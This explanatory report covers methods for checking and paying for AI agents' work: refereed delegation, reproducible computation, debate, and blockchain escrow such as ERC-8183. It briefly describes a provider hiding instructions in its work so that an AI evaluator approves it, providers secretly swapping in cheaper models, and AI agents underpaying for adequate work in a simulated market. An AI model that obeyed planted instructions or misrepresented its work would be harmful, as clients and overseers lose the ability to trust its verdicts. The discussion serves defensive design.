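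3. If the halfway hashes match, the parties must have diverged in the second half. If they differ, the parties diverged in the first half.
4. The referee divides that half in two and asks again, until one step remains. The parties agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
5. The referee carries out this single step and sees who is wrong.

Suppose a program has a million steps, and the two runs diverge at step 700,000. The parties agree at step 500,000, disagree at 750,000 and agree at 625,000. After these three rounds, 125,000 steps are still in dispute. Each round halves the number, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so about 20 rounds narrow a million steps to one. A billion steps would take about 30.

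The referee can also judge the disputed step without a copy of the machine's memory. One party sends only the parts that the step reads or changes, and the referee checks them against the hash both parties have accepted. If the program has *t* steps and the state has size *s*, the referee's work grows with log *t* + log *s*.

In the invoice job, this method could catch a provider who bills for five passes over the files but makes only one, or who secretly uses a cheaper model. A second provider reruns the job as the contract specifies, and the hashes differ. The client could referee the dispute on an ordinary laptop.

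At least one of the two providers has to be honest. If both use the same cheap model and report the same result, no dispute arises. The second provider should be independent of the first and preferably not know who the first is. Rerunning a job also costs about as much as running it, though the client could rerun only a few jobs chosen at random.

### Honest machines that disagree

Refereed delegation assumes that two honest parties always get identical results, but they often don't when they run neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI agents. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

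Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, split a long sum into parts and add them in parallel. Chips vary in how they split the sum, so their results differ slightly. Even one changed digit produces a different hash, which would make two honest providers appear to be in dispute. In a language model, a tiny difference can also change which word is chosen, after which the two runs may produce quite different texts.

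Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, solve this by making every chip add in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, produces results that are identical down to the last digit on different GPUs. It is slower because the chip cannot do as much in parallel. They measured how much longer each task took than with standard software:

| Model | Task | Extra time on a small GPU (T4) | Extra time on a larger GPU (A100) |
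|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | Running the model | 74% | 84% |
| DistilBERT | Training | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Running the model | 218% | 58% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Training | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Running the model | – | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | – | 126% |

For the largest model, two reproducible runs take about four times as much computing as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that a neural network ran correctly takes far more, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 or more times the computing of the run itself.

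Verde also changes how the referee narrows a dispute. When the dispute is about training a model, computing a hash of the whole model after every training step would take too long. The parties instead record a limited number of checkpoints, say 20, and send all the hashes at once. The referee finds the first pair that differs, and the parties rerun only the segment before it, with 20 new checkpoints. In total they repeat

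1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19

of the training, or a little over 5%. With 100 checkpoints they would repeat only about 1%, but storing the checkpoints could take several terabytes. Once the referee has found the training step, the parties narrow the dispute to a single mathematical operation within it, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power that the full model requires.

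*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and tolerates small differences. Before anyone uses the model, its owner measures how much each operation's result varies between types of GPU and publishes thresholds from these measurements. A provider runs the model with ordinary software and posts a hash of the result. Anyone who reruns it and gets a result outside the thresholds can open a dispute within a set period. The two sides then divide the computation into parts, find the first part where their results differ by more than the thresholds allow, and repeat this within that part until they reach a single operation.

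There are two ways to judge that operation. A program can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause, which takes little computation but is lenient. Or a small committee can repeat the operation and vote on whether the result is within the published thresholds, which come from measurements and are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for the language models tested. Yao and colleagues attacked their own system, using small changes to try to alter the final answer without being caught. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on one model succeeded when the system used only the calculated limits. None succeeded with the measured thresholds, and the system did not flag any honest run as wrong.

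TAO added only 0.3% to the response time of a model with 8 billion parameters when nobody disputed the run. A challenger has to repeat the whole computation on comparable hardware, and most of the committee must be honest. Verde does not need a committee vote, but it slows down every run.

Neither system is ready for the invoice job. RepOps handles models that fit on one GPU, but the agents firms hire today usually run on many. TAO is designed for open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. A provider that rents a closed model from a large AI company cannot give a second provider a copy. The AI company would have to publish hashes of its model and let an outsider rerun it under a confidentiality agreement.

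### Debate before a weaker judge

Many disputes about an agent's work concern an argument rather than a computation. For example, one side says that two payments to a supplier were a mistake, and the other says that the supplier split the bill. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed settling such questions through debate. Two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each attacks the other's weakest claim and defends its own with more specific ones, until the argument narrows to something the judge can check.

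For the two payments, the debaters might begin with how the supplier usually bills and end with whether a particular delivery note lists 40 boxes or 80. A clerk can check that by opening the note. As in refereed delegation, the judge has to examine only one point.

In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

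In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and the judges had not read the story. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that a program had checked against the text, much as the parties to an invoice dispute could cite documents. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. AI judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

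A larger study the same year, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. The results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This is fairly encouraging for the invoice job, where the agent has read all 40,000 lines and the clerk has not, although debaters cannot quote a phone call that nobody wrote down.

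Debate can fail when an argument is wrong but neither side can locate the mistake, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Suppose the provider's model defends its list with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be right. The other debater is fairly sure the conclusion is false, but every step looks plausible. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 37%. But if only one step is wrong and the debater challenges a step at random, its chance of picking the wrong one is 1 in 1,000. The judge will probably look at a good step and side with the provider.

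In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that deals with part of this problem. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, and the debate continues with that claim. The researchers prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof requires that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion, so a long, correct argument could still lose if slight doubt about any step would make it fail. The theorem does not establish that today's language models would behave this way.

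Until there is better evidence, a contract can avoid the problem by limiting the length of the argument. It could require the provider to reduce its case for each disputed line to one claim that a clerk can check against the documents in ten minutes. Any line the provider cannot defend this way would count as a false alarm. This rule will sometimes penalize a provider that is right, so it suits a test that already allows some false alarms better than one where a single line decides the fee.

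### Records needed for a rerun

A referee can repeat only what someone has recorded. In TAO, the provider posts a hash that covers the model's internal numbers and structure, the input, the output, the type of chip, the software versions and the number format. An agent needs a longer record, because it also uses tools and may work for hours. For the invoice job, the provider should keep:

- The exact version of every model. A product name is not enough, because the company behind it may update the model without changing the name.
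- All prompts, including the provider's standing instructions and any messages between agents.
- The version of each tool and every answer it returned. If the agent looked up an exchange rate, a rerun should use the saved rate, since a new request might return a different one.
- The data as they were at the start, including the client's list of discounts and billing arrangements.
- The random seeds and settings. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a seed is the starting number that makes those choices repeatable.
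- The type of hardware and the versions of the software that ran on it.

A provider that does not want to show its prompts to every client can deliver the work with a hash of the complete record, and reveal the record only to a referee if there is a dispute. The hash prevents the provider from changing the record later, but the record could be false from the start. For example, the provider could name an expensive model when it used a cheap one. A rerun with the expensive model could expose this, because the results would differ.

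A provider that rents its model may be unable to set the seed, and the model's owner may withdraw that version within months. The parties should then agree in advance how similar a rerun has to be. For example, if they run the agent three times before the contract starts and any two runs share at least 95% of the lines they flag, they could use 95% as the standard. If a later rerun shares only half of its flagged lines with the delivered list, something about the original run was probably different, and someone else would have to find out what. The provider should keep all of these records at least until the client's deadline for making a claim.

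### A correct run of the wrong job

All of these methods compare the work with a specification, and the specification may be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could book a flight to Rome in May and a hotel in Oslo in June, prove that it had met every condition, and collect its fee.

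This problem grows more prominent as proofs get easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that specializes in formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make, now that AI does much of the work of constructing proofs. Proving that the invoice program follows its matching rule doesn't show that the rule makes sense for a wholesaler.

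The parties can look for such mistakes before they sign. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using an AI model to draft the formal rules, explain them in ordinary language, and search for results that satisfy the rules but are useless. The family would see the trip to Rome and Oslo among these results and add a condition about dates and places. For the invoices, the search might produce a list of only the 100 most obvious errors, which would stay within the limit on false alarms but miss hundreds of other errors.

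## Escrow on a blockchain and the evaluator who releases it

Someone has to release the 10,000 dollars, however the parties check the invoice job. Until then, a smart contract can hold the money. A smart contract is a program that pays out by fixed rules and runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept in identical copies on many computers.

All the computers must get the same result when they run the program, so that their copies stay identical. The program can therefore use only data already on the blockchain. It cannot open the list of 600 errors or phone the purchasing manager. Programmers call the difficulty of getting outside facts into such a program the blockchain oracle problem. A blockchain oracle is the person or system that reports those facts.

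The test oracle problem is different because it requires someone to know whether the work is correct. Suppose a clerk reports 27 false alarms to the smart contract and signs the report with a digital key. The contract can confirm that the report came from the clerk and that nobody altered it, which solves the blockchain oracle problem. But if the clerk misjudged the discounts, the contract will act on the wrong count.

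A program can judge the result of a few jobs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain systems for paying agents, tests an escrow with the job of computing a document's hash. In two of the three setups, the evaluator is a program on the blockchain that recomputes the hash and compares the results. The documents are at most 42 kilobytes, smaller than many scans of a single invoice. When no program can judge the work, a person or a model has to decide. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) describes a November proposal in which a smart contract enforces the payment rules and human reviewers settle disputes about quality.

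### How ERC-8183 works

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow for agents' work on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. The client creates a job by naming an evaluator, an expiry date and a description of the work, and chooses the provider then or later. Once they have set a price, the client pays it into escrow. A job can be in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Who can change it |
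|---|---|---|
| Open | The escrow holds no money yet | The client can pay in (Funded) or cancel (Rejected) |
| Funded | The escrow holds the fee | The provider can submit work (Submitted), the evaluator can reject (Rejected), and anyone can trigger a refund after expiry (Expired) |
| Submitted | The provider has reported the work as finished | The evaluator can approve (Completed) or reject (Rejected), and anyone can trigger a refund after expiry (Expired) |
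| Completed | The provider has the fee, minus any platform charge | Nobody |
| Rejected | The client has any money it paid in | Nobody |
| Expired | The client has its money back | Nobody |

The client cannot withdraw the money after depositing it, which protects the provider while the agent works. This protection is incomplete because the evaluator can reject the job before the provider submits anything.

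To submit the invoice job, the provider would record a hash of the finished list on the blockchain and store the list elsewhere. If the parties later disagree about which version the provider delivered, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the recorded hash. A developer points out in *ERC-8183*, the standard's discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, that once the hashes match, any remaining dispute is about quality. But the contract does not check that the client received the file or that the file contains anything.

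The draft's text and sample code differ in places. In the text, the client confirms the expected price when paying, which prevents last-minute changes, but the sample code omits this check. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the payment goes through, up to the amount the client has authorized the contract to take.

ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026, and it is hard to tell how many people use it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, describes its use early in the year as limited and traces its design to an earlier system on Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that two other blockchains, World Chain and BNB Chain, support it. ASPERN's company dashboard, *Test purchase*, shows 411,662 jobs between agents on the blockchain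 Base and 1.0 million dollars settled between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job was worth about 2.40 dollars. The dashboard does not show how many of the jobs used ERC-8183.

### Rejections without reasons

A rejection under ERC-8183 can be falsifiable, but nothing in the standard requires it:

| Part of a falsifiable rejection | What ERC-8183 provides |
|---|---|
| A criterion fixed before the work starts | A description that nobody can change later, but which may be vague |
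| A named check | Nothing |
| Evidence | An optional reason, such as a hash of the evidence, which the evaluator may leave empty |
| A result that others can reproduce | Only if the evaluator is a public program or publishes its check |
| An outcome that would prove the rejection wrong | Nothing, because a rejection is final |
| A deadline | The expiry date, although missing it has the same effect as rejecting |

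The client may also name itself as evaluator. The wholesaler could then reject the list without giving a reason, take back its 10,000 dollars and still use the list. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. For valuable jobs, they recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring them to stake money.

Even a recorded reason may not concern the work. In *ERC-8183* (2026), another page of the forum discussion, the operator of an automated evaluator called AHM published its record for test job 3. AHM gave a score of 58, a grade of D and a confidence level of "INSUFFICIENT", and approved the job. Confidence was low because the provider's blockchain wallet had no transaction history. According to the same page, AHM had rejected test job 7 with the same score and grade. Neither job involved real money. The hash of the job 3 record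 matches the one on the blockchain, so anyone can confirm that AHM committed to that record at the time. But the record contains no check of the work that a second evaluator could repeat.

### When the evaluator does not answer

Under ERC-8183, the client can get its money back if the evaluator has not decided by the expiry date, even if the provider has submitted the work. This protects a client whose provider delivered worthless work while the evaluator was offline. Under deemed acceptance, by contrast, a client that misses its deadline owes the fee, which protects the provider from a client that prefers not to answer.

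A client that is its own evaluator can get its money back by letting the job expire, which may harm its reputation less than unfairly rejecting the work would. Crapis and colleagues suggest treating an expired job as neutral or mildly negative for whichever party failed to act.

The evaluator may also run out of time. In the draft's sample code, an evaluator can still approve the work after the expiry date if nobody has claimed the refund, but a client can have a program claim it within seconds. The erc-8183 project's reference code on GitHub gives the evaluator one extra hour. This helps an automatic evaluator, but a clerk needs more than 13 hours to check 400 invoice lines. The draft's sample code also accepts jobs that expire in little more than five minutes. In *ERC-8183*, an implementer recommends at least a day, because short deadlines can make a provider look at fault when the client's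 process was too slow.

Some escrows have no default outcome. CodeHawks' *No fallback mechanism for unresolved disputes* (2023), an audit finding about a different smart contract, warns that the money could be lost if the arbiter stopped responding during a dispute, because only the arbiter could release it.

BNB Chain's *APEX v1 · Design* (2026) builds on ERC-8183 but reverses its default. In its example, the client deposits 100 dollars and has three days after delivery to dispute the work. If it does not, anyone can trigger the payment, and the provider receives 95 dollars after a 5% platform fee. If the client disputes the work, the provider can still collect unless three approved voters reject it within the same three days. BNB Chain chose this rule after an audit found that a client could otherwise open a dispute for free, wait for the expiry date and take the refund. A provider who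 forgets to collect before the expiry date can still lose the money, because the client may then claim the refund first.

What should happen by default when the evaluator doesn't respond depends on who controls it. If the client does, silence should lead to payment, because the client could otherwise keep both the work and the money by doing nothing. If an independent evaluator has gone offline, neither party is at fault, and replacing the evaluator would be fairer than defaulting to payment or a refund. ERC-8183 has no way to replace an evaluator once the client has created the job.

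### What add-ons can repair

When creating a job, the client can attach a program called a hook, which runs before and after most actions and can block them. For example, a hook could block any rejection that lacks a reason, or require that the reason match a file listing the failed invoice lines.

A hook cannot block the refund after a job expires. Crapis and colleagues made this exception so that a faulty hook could not trap the client's money, but it also lets an evaluator avoid a rule that rejections need evidence. The evaluator can let the job expire instead, and the client will get the same refund. A dishonest client could even attach a hook that blocks every approval, then collect the refund at expiry. The draft advises clients to use audited hooks, but the provider also needs to read the hook before starting work.

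A more thorough repair is to make the evaluator a smart contract that issues a provisional verdict, allows time for objections, and only then approves or rejects the job. BNB Chain's design works roughly like this, with the voters deciding disputes. But every rejection it issues carries the same reason code, which records only that the voters rejected the work. The voters also receive none of the 100 dollars in the example, so it is unclear why they would spend hours reviewing a difficult job.

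yongqjn (2026), in *feat*, proposes changing the reference code so that a provider can claim part of the fee before finishing the whole job. The proposal would also stop clients from hiring themselves to build up a false reputation. It was still awaiting a decision in June 2026.

Crapis and colleagues mention reputation more often than any other remedy. They recommend a companion standard, ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes it as three public registries for agents' identities, feedback from clients and independent checks of agents' work. A provider could use these registries to avoid a client that rejects everything. However, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a good record may pass to someone who did not earn it.

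### Why the standard is so small

Crapis and colleagues wanted a minimal core that is easy to implement and combine with other programs. They argue that many jobs need only a client that locks up money, a provider that submits work and one evaluator that decides. Reputation, bidding and special fees can go into hooks. The core therefore suits many kinds of evaluator, from a clerk to a program that checks proofs.

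Several participants in *ERC-8183*, the opening page of the forum discussion, objected to this division. One argued that payment should be the default, since disputes ought to be rare, and that the parties might record nothing on the blockchain unless there is a dispute. A developer of Alkahest, a competing escrow system, wanted the standard to let a rejected job return to the funded state, so that the provider could make a small correction or another provider could try. Under ERC-8183 the client has to create a new job. The developer also thought the standard prescribed too much about how parties agree on a price, and worried that organizations could use the standards process to promote their own products.

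The operator of a similar system outside the blockchain wrote that most of the complexity was in the evaluator, which ERC-8183 treats as just an address. This seems the most serious objection. An escrow with six well-defined states is useful, but the invoice dispute is about the discounts, and the standard leaves the decision about them to whoever controls the evaluator's address.

After test job 3, the developer of another version asked whether evaluators should be able to abstain. AHM's operator opposed this, arguing that evaluators who could abstain without penalty would have less reason to improve, and that a job might pass from one evaluator to the next without a decision. The operator preferred a verdict with a low-confidence warning, and the developer agreed. But the warning does not change the payment. In a real job with the same verdict, the evaluator would have released the whole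 fee to the provider despite its low confidence in the score. A limited right to abstain, followed by one replacement evaluator, would avoid both this result and an endless chain of evaluators.

### Attacks on evaluators

An evaluator's decision on the invoice job is worth 10,000 dollars to the provider. Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt it:

- Bribery. The provider secretly pays the evaluator to approve bad work.
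- False identities. An attacker registers many evaluators to improve the odds that the system picks one of them.
- Collusion. The same person controls the provider and the evaluator. The job then ends in a normal-looking approval, even if the client received nothing.
- Substitution. When a system assigns evaluators through a public transaction, an attacker gets a different transaction in first and installs a malicious evaluator.

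False identities and substitution mainly threaten systems that assign an evaluator from a pool. In ERC-8183's basic form, the client names the evaluator at the start and nobody can change the choice. The provider and evaluator can still collude if the provider persuades the client to name an evaluator who only appears independent. A smart contract can check that the provider and evaluator use different addresses, but not that different people control them.

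Mao and colleagues present these attacks as hypothetical scenarios. They class collusion to drain an escrow as one of their more speculative threats because fewer works directly support it. Their proposed defenses include bonds that dishonest evaluators lose, randomly selected committees, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns among evaluators.

In *ERC-8183*, a developer describes a version that draws a single evaluator at random from a pool of participants who have staked money. This prevents clients from judging their own jobs. If an attacker controls 10% of the pool, the attacker's evaluators will judge one job in ten on average. An attacker who submits ten worthless jobs then has a 65% chance of getting paid for at least one. If three independently drawn evaluators decide by majority vote, the attacker's chance falls to 2.8% for a given job and 25% for at least one in ten.

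AI models on a committee may be less independent of one another than they look. ThoughtProof, which develops evaluation software, reported a small test on the forum's opening page. Models from three companies judged 50 clear cases and 50 borderline ones. They disagreed on one clear case and ten borderline ones, and two of the three models were almost equally strict. ThoughtProof wrote the borderline cases itself and acknowledged that ten disagreements were too few for firm conclusions.

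A provider may also be able to manipulate an AI evaluator through the work itself. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes an evaluator agent that compares the work with the task description and scores its quality. Mao and colleagues warn more generally that one agent can hide instructions in text that another will read. The provider's notes on the invoices might contain a sentence telling the evaluator to approve everything.

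Fees can give even an honest evaluator a reason to approve bad work. In the draft's sample code, evaluators earn a fee only when they approve. With a 1% fee, an evaluator would earn 100 dollars for approving the invoice job and nothing for rejecting it. The developer of the version with random evaluators planned to charge for both verdicts, which removes this bias. But on a five-dollar job, the evaluator's share under that plan was two cents, which would pay for about two seconds of a clerk's time.

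### Agents that pay other agents

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) measured how AI agents behave when they judge and pay for one another's work. Their simulated market started with 25 agents, five from each of five inexpensive models, including GPT 5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent could order work and do it. The 234 tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers could score the results, but the agent that ordered the work did not see the score.

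In each of 24 rounds, agents posted tasks as clients, other agents submitted secret bids, and each client chose a provider. The provider was guaranteed half its bid, and the client decided how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the work. The market recorded how much agents paid and received. Every six rounds, it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Liu and colleagues ran each version of the market ten times.

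Clients underpaid for 14% of adequate work, meaning they paid less than 95% of the bid for work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They recognized excellent work and complete failures fairly easily, but were poor at judging the work in between. For work that scored above 0 and below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

The 14% figure measures underpayment rather than outright rejection, since the provider always received at least half of its bid. If all jobs cost the same and every underpaid provider got only half, providers would lose 7% of their fees for adequate work. To average $10,000 per job, a provider would then have to charge about $10,750. Under ERC-8183, a provider loses the whole fee when its work is wrongly rejected, so the same error rate could lose providers twice as much.

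Instructing the agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce underpayment. Telling them which model they were dealing with made them trade mostly with copies of the same model, without the expected improvement in quality or wealth. Replacing agents six times as fast reduced both quality and wealth. Agents that paid a larger share of the provider's winning bid when they were clients tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a reward for a good reputation, but richer agents may simply have been able to pay more.

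Despite the underpayment, the market created 1.58 times as much value per completed task as agents working alone, after subtracting computing costs. Some unfair payments may therefore be tolerable if trade moves each task to an agent that does it well. Liu and colleagues did not test an outside evaluator or vary the guaranteed half, so the experiment cannot show whether either change would reduce underpayment. Stronger models might also judge the work more accurately.

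## Bonded challenges and jury votes

Under ERC-8183, an evaluator has to judge every job before the provider gets paid, even if nobody complains. An optimistic design pays by default. The provider delivers the list of 600 errors and stakes a bond on it, and the client has, say, ten working days to object. If the client does not object, the escrow pays the fee and returns the bond. An adjudicator examines the work only if the client disputes the list and stakes its own bond, and the losing party forfeits its bond.

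*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes how UMA, a blockchain oracle, settles factual questions. Someone proposes an answer and backs it with a bond. The challenge window lasts between two hours and two days, and an unchallenged answer becomes final. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital token decide it within another two to four days. Only about 1.5% of proposed answers are challenged.

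If an adjudication costs 500 dollars and clients dispute 1.5% of jobs, the average cost is 7.50 dollars a job, compared with 300 dollars for having a clerk check a sample of every list. But this comparison makes the optimistic design look better than it is, because a client that checks nothing does not know when to object.

### A dispute procedure for agents

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues proposed an optimistic procedure for agents' work. It builds on their rule that a client should split a task until each part has an available check. In the invoice job it might go like this:

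1. The client separates the arithmetic, which a program can check, from the discounts, which it cannot.
2. The provider puts a stake into escrow before starting work.
3. After delivery, the work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within the dispute period and posts a matching bond.
4. A program tries to settle the dispute, for example by comparing the disputed amounts again.
5. If that fails, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and a smart contract moves the money accordingly.
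6. If someone discovers an error after the dispute period, the provider's reputation score falls, even if it owes nothing.

The panel exists because splitting a task doesn't always make it easy to judge. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric. They also want contracts to protect the provider, for example by compensating it if the client cancels.

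The proposal is an untested sketch with no figures for the size of the bond or the length of the dispute period. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if thorough checking is expensive, clients with little money may have to accept unverified or optimistic arrangements and bear more of the risk. They therefore want a minimum level of reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions.

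### How large a bond has to be

A bond should make it unprofitable to challenge good work. Suppose the client knows the list is good but challenges it anyway, hoping the adjudicator makes a mistake. Let *V* be the refund the client would get, *c* its cost of bringing the challenge, *e* the chance that the adjudicator decides wrongly and *B* the bond each side stakes. The winner takes the loser's bond.

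With probability *e*, the client wins the refund and the provider's bond. With probability 1 − *e*, it loses its own bond. It pays *c* in both cases, so its average gain is

*e*(*V* + *B*) − (1 − *e*)*B* − *c* = *eV* − (1 − 2*e*)*B* − *c*.

If *e* is below one half, the client loses money on average when

*B* > (*eV* − *c*)/(1 − 2*e*).

If the refund is 10,000 dollars and a challenge costs the client 500 dollars, the bond that makes a false challenge unprofitable has to exceed 625 dollars when the adjudicator is wrong 10% of the time, and 17,500 dollars when it is wrong 40% of the time. At 50%, no bond is large enough, because the client is as likely to win the provider's bond as to lose its own, and a false challenge earns 4,500 dollars on average.

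A clear criterion therefore saves the parties money even before a dispute. If it reduces the adjudicator's error rate from 40% to 10%, each side can post a bond of 625 dollars instead of 17,500. Agreement among the experts in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, suggests an error rate of about 18% for one expert and 8% for a majority of three. At those rates, the bond would have to exceed about 2,030 dollars with one expert and 360 dollars with three, though three experts cost more.

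The error rate also depends on what the client disputes. A dishonest client would make a claim that an outsider can do little better than guess about, such as that a supplier had agreed to a discount by phone, rather than dispute a sum that anyone can recalculate. The rule borrowed from banking, that a criterion without a named check does not count, would exclude such claims.

### If the adjudicator keeps the loser's bond

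Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, analyzed a similar escrow. A buyer who is unhappy with a purchase stakes a wager that an arbiter will agree. The seller can either give in and let the buyer have its money back, or match the wager and let the arbiter decide. In the basic version, the winner gets the price and its own wager, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

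Schwartzbach ignores the cost of bringing a dispute. For a price *x* and an error rate *γ*, the wager then has to lie between

*xγ*/(1 − *γ*) and *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*.

Below the lower limit, a seller who delivered nothing would still fight, hoping for a mistake. Above the upper limit, an honest seller would give in, because a mistake by the arbiter would cost too much. In another version of the contract the winner takes the loser's wager, and the smallest sufficient wager is the same as in the formula above with *c* set to zero. These are the figures for a 10,000-dollar job:

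| Error rate | Winner takes the loser's bond, challenge costs $500 | Winner takes the loser's bond, challenge is free | Adjudicator keeps the loser's bond, challenge is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over $625 | over $1,250 | $1,111 to $90,000 |
| 20% | over $2,500 | over $3,333 | $2,500 to $40,000 |
| 30% | over $6,250 | over $7,500 | $4,286 to $23,333 |
| 40% | over $17,500 | over $20,000 | $6,667 to $15,000 |
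| 50% | none works | none works | none works |

The last column suggests that parties who don't know how reliable their adjudicator is would do better to let it keep the loser's bond. A bond equal to the fee then works at any error rate below one half, but only below one third if the winner takes the bond and challenges are free. However, an adjudicator who earns 10,000 dollars from every dispute has a reason to want more disputes, so the contract should cap its share.

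Large bonds also tie up money. A provider with 100 such jobs in progress and a 17,500-dollar bond on each would need 1.75 million dollars in escrow.

### Small jobs and unsure clients

A client with a justified complaint wins with probability 1 − *e*, so its average gain is

(1 − *e*)*V* + (1 − 2*e*)*B* − *c*.

Suppose the job cost 100 dollars, the adjudicator is wrong 10% of the time, and preparing the challenge takes a clerk four hours, or 120 dollars. Without bonds, the client can expect to spend 120 dollars to recover 90, so it will do better to write off the fee. A provider who knows this can deliver bad work without much risk.

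A larger bond helps in theory, because the client will probably win the provider's bond. At an error rate of 10%, the challenge is worth bringing once each side stakes more than 37.50 dollars. At 40%, each side would have to stake more than 300 dollars. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that UMA typically requires 750 dollars from each side. With that bond and an error rate of 10%, the client in the 100-dollar job would gain 570 dollars on average, but would lose 870 dollars one time in ten. Many small firms would not take that risk, and few providers would stake 750 dollars to earn 100.

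Grouping jobs is more practical. If the client has ordered 50 similar jobs from the same agent, it can check a random sample and bring one challenge against the whole batch. The refund at stake is then 5,000 dollars, while the challenge may cost only a little more than one over a single job.

The formula for false challenges also assumes that the client knows the work is good, but clients are often unsure. In the 10,000-dollar job with a 10% error rate, a bond of 625 dollars makes a false challenge break even, while a justified one earns 9,000 dollars on average. A client with any doubt about the work would therefore gain by challenging it. With a 10,000-dollar bond, a challenge pays only if the client thinks the work is at least 31% likely to be bad. The parties can therefore use the size of the bond to set how sure a client should be that the work is bad before challenging it.

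The parties cannot use the bond to make the client check the work. Suppose a 300-dollar check reliably exposes a bad list and the bond is 625 dollars. The check is worth paying for only if the client expects more than one list in 30 to be bad. A provider that skimps less often than that gives its clients no financial reason to check. One remedy is random audits, which Townsend found could beat fixed rules. The contract could require a check of one job in ten, chosen at random, whatever the client expects to find.

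### Challenges that provoke revenge

These calculations assume that people do whatever earns them the most money. Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening tested this assumption in the laboratory for a related contract, Maskin and Tirole's challenge-and-fine scheme. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) reports that the large fines provoked retaliation against people who had used the procedure legitimately.

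In Hart's coal mine example, a manager who has paid the fine for overstating her cost should in theory still accept the plant's offer, because she earns 10 dollars a ton by doing so. But if the fine has made her angry, she may refuse so that the plant has to pay a fine too. A plant that expects her to refuse may decide not to challenge the lie.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening then added the desire for revenge to their theory and designed a new mechanism to account for it. Most people told the truth under this mechanism. People may therefore accept challenges if the rules give the accused party less opportunity to retaliate.

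The evidence applies only partly to bonded challenges. In the coal example, the manager's own choice determines whether the plant pays a fine, while a provider with a bond at stake needs to convince an adjudicator. An angry provider can still take up the client's time by contesting a case it expects to lose, or refuse to work for that client again. Smaller bonds might provoke less anger, but they also do less to deter false challenges.

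### Juries paid to agree

If a dispute is about whether the provider ran the promised program, a referee can narrow it to a single step. For other disputes, some blockchain systems pay strangers to act as a jury. Nobody can check whether each juror read the evidence, so these systems pay jurors who vote with the majority and fine the rest.

The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people often settle on the same obvious choice when they cannot communicate. If each juror expects the others to vote for the truth, voting for the truth is the best way to get paid.

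Kleros, a system on Ethereum, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019, according to *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), which proposes a rival system. Would-be jurors stake Kleros's own token in a court that handles a particular type of dispute. The system draws jurors at random, favoring those with larger stakes. Each juror first publishes a hash of their vote combined with a secret number, then reveals the vote and the number, so jurors can't copy each other's votes. Jurors who voted with the majority receive fees and part of what the others lose. A party can appeal to a new jury with twice as many members plus one, so a jury of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31.

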